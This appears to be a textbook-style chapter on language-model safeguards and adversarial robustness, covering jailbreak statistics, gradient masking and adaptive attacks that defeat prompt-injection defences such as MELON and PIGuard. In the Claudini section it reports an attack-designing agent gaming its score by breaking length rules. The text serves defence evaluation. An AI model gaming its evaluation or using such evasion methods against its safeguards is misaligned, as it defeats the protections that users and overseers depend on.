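The weights w and the constant b come from training, and σ turns the result into a probability of harm between 0 and 1. The model has already computed a, so the probe adds almost no computation.

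A conversation may begin harmlessly and turn harmful only near the end, but the probe's training data has a single label for the whole conversation. With an ordinary loss, the probe would learn to score the harmless beginning as harmful too. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave the most weight to the passages the probe scored as most harmful. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens, so that one unusual word would not trigger a block.

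In the finished system, the probe checks every conversation and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. The system then combines both scores. This works well partly because the probe and the classifier make less similar mistakes than two classifiers do.

### How often safeguards fail or refuse too much

A test of safeguards has to measure how many harmless requests they block as well as how well they resist jailbreaks, because a model that refuses everything can't be jailbroken. Cunningham and colleagues measured both. They paid people to attack four versions of their system with questions about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A jailbreak counted as serious if it answered more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

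| System | Relative cost | Serious jailbreaks found | Real users' requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for request and reply | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The drop in computation is the clearest result. The last system also had the lowest rate of serious jailbreaks, but it had only one, which is too few for a firm comparison. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none.

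Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% with the 0.38% reported for Anthropic's original system. But their own version of the older design flagged only 0.073%, so the new design accounts for little of that improvement. At 0.05%, a service that receives a million requests a day would block about 500, some of them correctly.

A low overall block rate can hide a much higher rate for a small group of users. If 0.1% of requests concern biology and a system blocks half of them, those blocks add only 0.05 percentage points to its overall rate. Anthropic accepted a high block rate for biology users with Claude Fable 5, a leading model it released in June 2026. According to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic at first blocked almost all biology queries and sent them to a less capable model. An August update cut the number of biology-related requests handled this way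 by about 85%, but professional work in fields such as virology still went to the less capable model.

Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards involved a similar trade-off. The AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76* reports that the US government restricted the model three days after its release because of a jailbreak. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The 99% figure covers only that technique and doesn't measure how well the classifier blocks others.

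Timm and colleagues compared different companies' safeguards in July 2026. They divided known jailbreaks into 67 building blocks, combined these at random into 1,000 attacks, and had an expert put together 500 more. The table shows how many of these attacks were universal. The costs come from the report and from FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random attacks | Universal, of 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost to find one at random |
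|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The last two models may still be vulnerable despite their zeros, because the test left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies. Timm and colleagues expect such attacks to work better against the most robust models. The ranking measures only resistance to attack.

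Newer models have replaced some of these. In November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* put the success rate of a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons at 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts would be about 69% for Gemini 4 Neon and 25% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Real attempts are not independent, but the calculation shows why a low success rate per attempt may offer little protection against someone who keeps trying.

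Some benchmarks now measure both kinds of error. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index in December that combines how well models refuse harmful requests, including under attack, with how willing they are to answer harmless ones.

### The case that research is not making progress

Rando and colleagues argue that attacks on language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than pixel attacks, and that another decade of research may bring little progress.

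The definition is harder partly because attackers have more freedom. Anyone with an open model's weights can retrain it to stop refusing. Allowing retraining would be pointless in research on image classifiers, since an attacker who could retrain a classifier could just make it inaccurate.

People also disagree about which outputs count as harmful. Schwinn and colleagues note that some benchmarks treat reproducing copyrighted text as a security failure, even for models whose developers never tried to prevent it.

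The Fable 5 jailbreak led to a similar dispute. It got the model to find software vulnerabilities, but Anthropic found that several weaker models could find them too. Anthropic has since proposed a severity scale from 0 to 4, based on how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to use and how easily others could discover it. On this scale, a jailbreak that revealed the Log4Shell flaw in December 2021, before other tools could find it, would have been serious, but the same output would score 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

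The problem is harder to solve because defenders have no reliable way to find the worst attack. For images, they could train on examples from gradient attacks and try to prove that no change within a norm ball would fool the model. Schwinn and colleagues add that automated text attacks often fail even against undefended models, so a failed attack is weak evidence that a defence works.

Evaluation is harder because companies change their models without always saying so. Anthropic replaced the relevant Fable 5 classifier within three weeks of the model's release, so repeating the reported attack afterwards would have given a different result.

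Rando and colleagues also consider four opposing views. The first is that the work has become harder because researchers are finally studying real threats instead of a toy problem. Rando and colleagues accept that showing a dangerous attack can be useful even without a precise definition of harm. But for scientific understanding they, like Schwinn and colleagues, want narrower problems with exact rules, such as a limit on how much text an attacker may add.

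Rando and colleagues argue that an attacker can get around a ban on harmful outputs by splitting a request into harmless-looking questions. They are responding to the view that such a ban should be easier to achieve than correct classification, because an image classifier must label guacamole as "guacamole" and never give a cat that label, whereas a language model only has to avoid certain outputs. Anthropic's safeguards illustrate a further difficulty, which is that a model can't always decide from the output alone whether to help. Breaking into a computer, for example, may be a crime or a security test that its owner has ordered.

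Some researchers and companies hope that several imperfect layers of defence will be enough. If three layers each missed 10% of attacks independently, only 0.1% would get past all three. In practice, one trick may defeat several layers at once. The results for Anthropic's probe and classifier support using layers that make different mistakes. Rando and colleagues object that outsiders cannot thoroughly test complex, secret systems. Giving independent testers more access would partly meet this objection.

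The last view is that newer models are harder to attack. Rando and colleagues agree that this may be true of typical attacks but see barely any improvement against the worst ones. UK government tests suggest that their assessment is too pessimistic. According to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time government experts needed to find a universal jailbreak rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. These experts were skilled attackers looking for a powerful attack, so the increase is evidence of progress beyond typical cases.

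Even so, the institute found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that the institute's team had needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. New models are also not always safer than their predecessors. Timm and colleagues found that Grok 4.5 no longer had the universal biology jailbreaks of Grok 4.3 but had at least a comparable number in the other four areas they tested.

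## Checking a claim that a defence works

Developers usually support a claim of robustness by showing that attacks failed. But attacks can fail against a weak defence because the testers used old ones, stopped too early or followed a gradient that the defence had made useless. Anyone judging the claim has to rule out these explanations before concluding that the defence works.

### Old attacks and too few attempts

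Many tests of prompt injection use AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent carries out tasks such as banking or booking travel while reading text planted by an attacker. Its standard attack is a fixed text that a defence can learn to recognise. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found that this attack never succeeded against agents protected by PIGuard, a classifier that looks for injected instructions. They then had a language model rewrite the attack over six rounds, telling it only how often each version had worked. The success rate against an agent based on GPT-4o-mini rose to 28.0%.

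A fixed attack may also be too weak to test a defence. The standard AgentDojo attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, so any defence added to that model would have looked almost perfect.

The number of attempts matters as much as the choice of attack. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li had language models attack one another in 21 scenarios. The success rate was 0% to 1% when only the first attempt counted, and 8.3% to 19.0% when the attacker could see the replies and try 15 times.

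The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a similar increase in a test by the security firm Gray Swan. Attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the last two figures would have been about 38% and 99%. Some targets probably resisted almost everything the attacker tried. A tester therefore can't use the success rate of one attempt to calculate the risk of 100, and has to run all 100.

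### How a defence can hide the gradient

Gradient masking means that a defence makes the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. Suppose a classifier has a single input x and answers "frog" as long as the margin, 5.9 − 10x, is above zero. The original input is 0.52, and the attacker may change it by up to 0.1. The gradient of the margin is −10, so the attacker raises x, and the answer becomes wrong above 0.59. If a defender rounds x to the nearest 0.05 before classifying it, the gradient is zero almost everywhere, and the attacker can't use it to choose a direction. Raising x to 0.62 still produces a wrong answer, because 0.62 rounds to 0.60, where the margin is −0.1.

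| x | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin without rounding | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| Margin with rounding | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

With rounding, the margin falls in steps. Its slope is zero except at the jumps, where it is undefined, so a gradient attack that starts at 0.52 never moves. But the classifier still fails within the permitted range, now from 0.575 instead of 0.59. An attacker who picks random values in that range finds an error 22.5% of the time.

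*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) introduced a way around such steps, called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker computes the model's answer with the rounding, but the gradient as if the rounding were a smooth function. In the example, this restores the slope of −10, and two steps of 0.03 move the input from 0.52 to 0.58, where the classifier is wrong. If a defence is random, the attacker averages the gradient over many runs.

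Thermometer encoding, a published defence, works much like the rounding. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Combined with adversarial training, it seemed to keep 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 0.031 per pixel value, about 8/255. Adversarial examples made on a different network reduced accuracy to 67%, and BPDA reduced it to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding kept about 50%, so the encoding had made the network less robust. The combined defence's adversarial training had used examples from an attack that the encoding weakened.

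Athalye and colleagues list five signs of gradient masking:

- A one-step attack does more damage than a many-step one.
- A black-box attack does more damage than a white-box one. Someone with the weights can do everything an outsider can, so the white-box attack should be at least as strong. Thermometer encoding showed this sign.
- The attack success rate does not reach 100% however large ε becomes. At ε = 0.5, an attacker can turn every picture into the same grey square, so a classifier can be right about only one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. If it still scores 40%, the attack is failing.
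- Random guesses inside the norm ball find errors that the gradient attack misses.
- Raising ε substantially does not raise the success rate.

Researchers began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence did not rely on masking. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn that a defence can rely on masking without showing any of them. Any one of the signs is a reason to distrust the result, but testers still need an attack designed for the defence even when they see none.

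### Two rounds of broken image defences

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. The researchers broke six of these completely and one partly, within the limits each defence's designers had set. The other two used adversarial training, and their claims held up.

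Some designers ruled out attacks that later broke their defences. One defence randomly resized and padded each picture, and its designers considered it computationally impossible to attack many of the random choices at once. Averaging the gradient over those choices cut accuracy from 32.8% to zero. PixelDefend, an early purification method, fell from 46% to 9% accuracy under BPDA, although its designers had thought that attacking the whole system would be too difficult and require too much computation.

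By 2020 nearly all new defences came with some kind of adaptive test, compared with about a third in 2018. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defences from leading conferences and broke all of them. Most added no robustness. The original testers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one.

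Another common fault was a loss that could score a failed attack above a successful one. Suppose an attack must fool a classifier and also avoid a detector, and its loss adds a score for each. A picture that scores 10 on the classifier and 0 on the detector totals 10, even though the detector catches it, while a picture that scores 3 on both fools the whole system but totals only 6. The attack would fail even with a perfect search, because the search would return the first picture.

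Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen defences, and their successful attacks were simpler than the ones the defences' designers had tried. They needed no new techniques, but no single attack worked on all thirteen. They concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" because each one has to suit its defence.

### Twelve defences for language models

Tests of defences for language models later repeated many of these mistakes. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues bypassed eight defences for agents, and more than half of their attacks succeeded against each one. In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues published a broader test, *The Attacker Moves Second* (USENIX Security 2026), in which they attacked twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The original evaluations of most of these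 defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

All their attacks repeat the same four steps: propose some inputs, score the results, select the best and use them to update the search. They carried out these steps in four ways:

- Gradient-guided token search, which they used on only one defence because they consider current versions unreliable.
- Reinforcement learning, in which the attacking model had five attempts per session to improve an attack, in 32 sessions for each example.
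- Evolutionary search, in which a language model rewrites promising attacks using feedback on earlier attempts.
- A contest with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people wrote their own attacks.

The table shows the highest success rate reported for an automated attack on each defence.

| Type of defence | Defence | Best automated attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra text in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Search | Over 95% |
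| | RPO | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | Search | 96% |
| Separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Search | Over 90% |
| | PIGuard | Search | 71% |
| Hidden check | MELON | Search | 95% |
| | Data Sentinel | Reinforcement learning | Over 80% |

The figure for Data Sentinel measures how accurately the model performed the attacker's task instead of the user's. The attack got past the defence in every case.

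Several attacks exploited how the defence worked. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after any untrusted text to keep the model focused on it, so the search produced text that presented the harmful action as a necessary step in that request. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request to summarise what it read, and raises an alarm if the agent uses the same tools again. The search found texts that told the agent to ignore the hidden instructions when summarising. Even when the search had no information about how MELON worked, its attacks succeeded 76% of the time.

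The human contestants beat all 40 challenges in the competition. On a selected set of cases, they collectively succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. The human result combines the efforts of hundreds of people, so it doesn't mean that a typical person would do better than the search.

Nasr and colleagues followed each defence's original test where they could, so readers can't use the percentages to rank the defences. They also assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and did not try to find the minimum needed. Their automated attacks are also less reliable than PGD is on images.

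Scoring caused problems too. In one run, the attacking model learned to repeat a string many times, because language models tend to copy repeated text. This raised its score but revealed no weakness in the defence. The researchers therefore checked all the successful attacks by hand.

The twelve defences also left out an important type, which strictly limits the actions an agent can take, whatever it reads. Ma and colleagues later tested several defences of this type. Progent restricts which tools the agent may use, while CaMeL and ROPE track where information comes from, so that text on a web page can't determine who receives a payment. Against GPT-4o-mini, their adaptive attack succeeded 7.7% of the time with Progent and 52.4% without a defence. Such limits can make an agent less useful. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it reduced the number of completed tasks the most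 on four of the five models.

### Agents that break defences by themselves

AI agents can now do part of the work of designing an adaptive attack. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) gives agents the code of 51 published image defences and 24 simplified ones from a course on the subject. An agent counts as breaking a defence if it cuts the model's accuracy to less than half of what it was on clean images.

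In the first version, from March 2025, the best model on the published defences broke 21% of them, and a different model did best on the course exercises, breaking 75%. The agents worked in four stages. On the 51 published defences, the best agent got 31 to run in the required form, obtained gradients from 22, carried out a one-step attack on 13 and broke 11 with PGD. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the agents kept calling functions that version didn't have. The low success rate is therefore partly due to trouble with old code rather than strong defences.

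In the conference version, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) combined several agents, which raised the share broken to 37% of published defences and 87% of exercises. The best single model they name, Claude Opus 4, broke 30% of the published defences. Much stronger models have come out since, so the current figure is probably higher.

*Claudini* (2026) describes agents that design new attack methods. The researchers gave them more than 30 published methods for attacking language models and let them write, test and improve their own. The best new method made an OpenAI model that checks for harmful requests accept up to 80% of those in the test, compared with 48% for the best published method. New methods developed on unrelated models also forced a 70-billion-parameter version of MetaSecAlign to give a chosen reply every time, while the best tuned older method succeeded 82% of the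 time.

These attacks need the model's weights, and the agents mostly recombined known ideas. One agent also started to cheat when it ran out of improvements, for example by making the attack text longer than the rules allowed. Its score improved on the example it was working on but not on new ones. Anyone testing with agents should enforce the limits in separate code and hide some examples from them.

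The 2020 conclusion that adaptive attacks can't be automated is therefore out of date, although agents don't yet replace experts. *Claudini* proposes that attacks designed by agents become the minimum test for any new defence. This is reasonable, since in early 2025 an agent's attempt to break one image defence cost between $0.51 and $3.74. Developers can repeat such a test whenever they change the system, but attackers can use the same tools.

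Passing an automated test is weaker evidence than failing one. *APEX* (2026), which presents a defence for agents, reports a 0% success rate under adaptive attack on two benchmarks. It also tried AutoDojo on a third, but left this out of its adaptive results because AutoDojo hardly improved on the original attacks. The paper acknowledges that this setting needs stronger attacks.

### A procedure for judging a claim

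1. Write the claim so that a test could refute it. It should state the permitted changes, what the attacker knows, how many attempts are allowed and what success rate to expect. Then compare the permitted changes with what real attackers can do.
2. Run the defence. Carlini and colleagues found 211 suitable papers with public code, but could get the defences from only 46 to work. If the code doesn't run, nobody can check the claim.
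3. Run the same attack without the defence. If it fails there too, it is too weak to show anything.
4. Examine the adaptive effort. The attackers should have known how the defence works, changed their attack to suit it and continued until more attempts stopped helping. Look for the signs of gradient masking, and use more than one kind of search. Jain and colleagues found up to 2.4 times as many different successful attacks by combining three attacking models as with the best one alone.
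5. Check that the examples are valid. They must stay within the permitted changes and obey any domain constraints. People should confirm that the original label still fits, or that a reply counted as harmful really is.
6. Measure the effect on ordinary users. For a classifier, this is the loss of clean accuracy, and for a language model, the share of harmless requests it refuses or tasks it no longer completes.
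7. Try at least one type of attack that the developers did not use in training. For a pixel defence, it could be a change of colour or a rotation.

A claim to have broken a defence needs the same checks. In 2024 a group attacked Ensemble Everything Everywhere, an image defence that combines a network's answers at several noisy resolutions. A bug in their code made the changes to the images ten times larger than the limit, so their result did not show that the defence failed. With the bug fixed, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues still reduced the defence's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 62% to 11% (*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, 2024).

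### Applying the procedure to PIGuard

The claim to test is that PIGuard stops prompt injections. The attacker can write one piece of text that the agent will read, such as a hotel review, but can't change the user's request. This is a realistic threat for an agent that reads web pages or email.

The 0% result for the standard attack is some evidence that the defence works on GPT-4o-mini, because without a defence that attack succeeded in 43% to 88% of cases, depending on the type of task. The same result on Claude Haiku 4.5 would have been almost no evidence.

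Adaptive attacks refute the claim. Ma and colleagues reached a 28.0% success rate on GPT-4o-mini with six rounds of rewriting and no knowledge of the defence. Nasr and colleagues reached 71% when their search had access to PIGuard's confidence scores. The two tests used different tasks, so the difference between these rates doesn't measure how much the scores helped.

The examples appear valid. In both tests, an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the attacker's task, and Nasr and colleagues checked their successes by hand. Ma and colleagues changed only the injected text on the page.

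PIGuard also removed harmless text that agents needed, which cut the share of ordinary tasks they completed by a quarter to a half on every model.

PIGuard was trained on known injections and harmless prompts, so a tester can try an unfamiliar type of attack by using injections that read like ordinary data. These injections work best when the user tells the agent to do whatever a document says, such as completing a to-do list. On these tasks, the adaptive attack succeeded 54.2% of the time, compared with 17.3% when the user specified everything.

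PIGuard reduces the risk of prompt injection but does not eliminate it. On GPT-4o-mini, it cut the adaptive attack's success rate from 52.4% to 28.0%. Progent cut it to 7.7% and lowered the task completion rate by at most seven percentage points. Progent is therefore the better choice if the developer can specify which tools each task needs.

### Worst-case tests and the attacker's costs

Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence that only slows attackers down does not make a model more robust, even if making an adversarial example takes ten seconds instead of one. Nasr and colleagues similarly would not call a defence secure if a cluster of graphics processors could break it in a day.

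This strict standard makes sense when one successful attack could do great harm or when many people can reuse it. A jailbreak that costs $14,000 to find costs $14 per person if 1,000 people use it.

For other attacks, a higher cost can be enough to make attackers give up. On average, an attempt is profitable only if

p · G > c

where p is the chance of success, G the gain from a success and c the cost of an attempt. Suppose a successful attack earns $100 and a filter lowers the success rate from 28% to 5%. If an attempt costs $1, the attack still pays. If the service bans the account after each attempt and a new one costs $10, the filter makes the attack unprofitable. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors are useful against unsophisticated attackers, as one part of a larger defence.

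*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* puts the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for hacking requests to Grok 4.5 at $24. It also points out that if one model refuses an attacker, they will probably try another, so making one model more expensive to attack may not prevent the harm. Its cost figures assume an attacker with little expertise who uses FAR.AI's own tools, and a skilled person may find a jailbreak for less.

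A developer can reasonably claim that a defence makes attacks harder, but should say which attacker and tools they have assumed. They should also date the claim, because a better automated attack can make it obsolete even if the defence hasn't changed.
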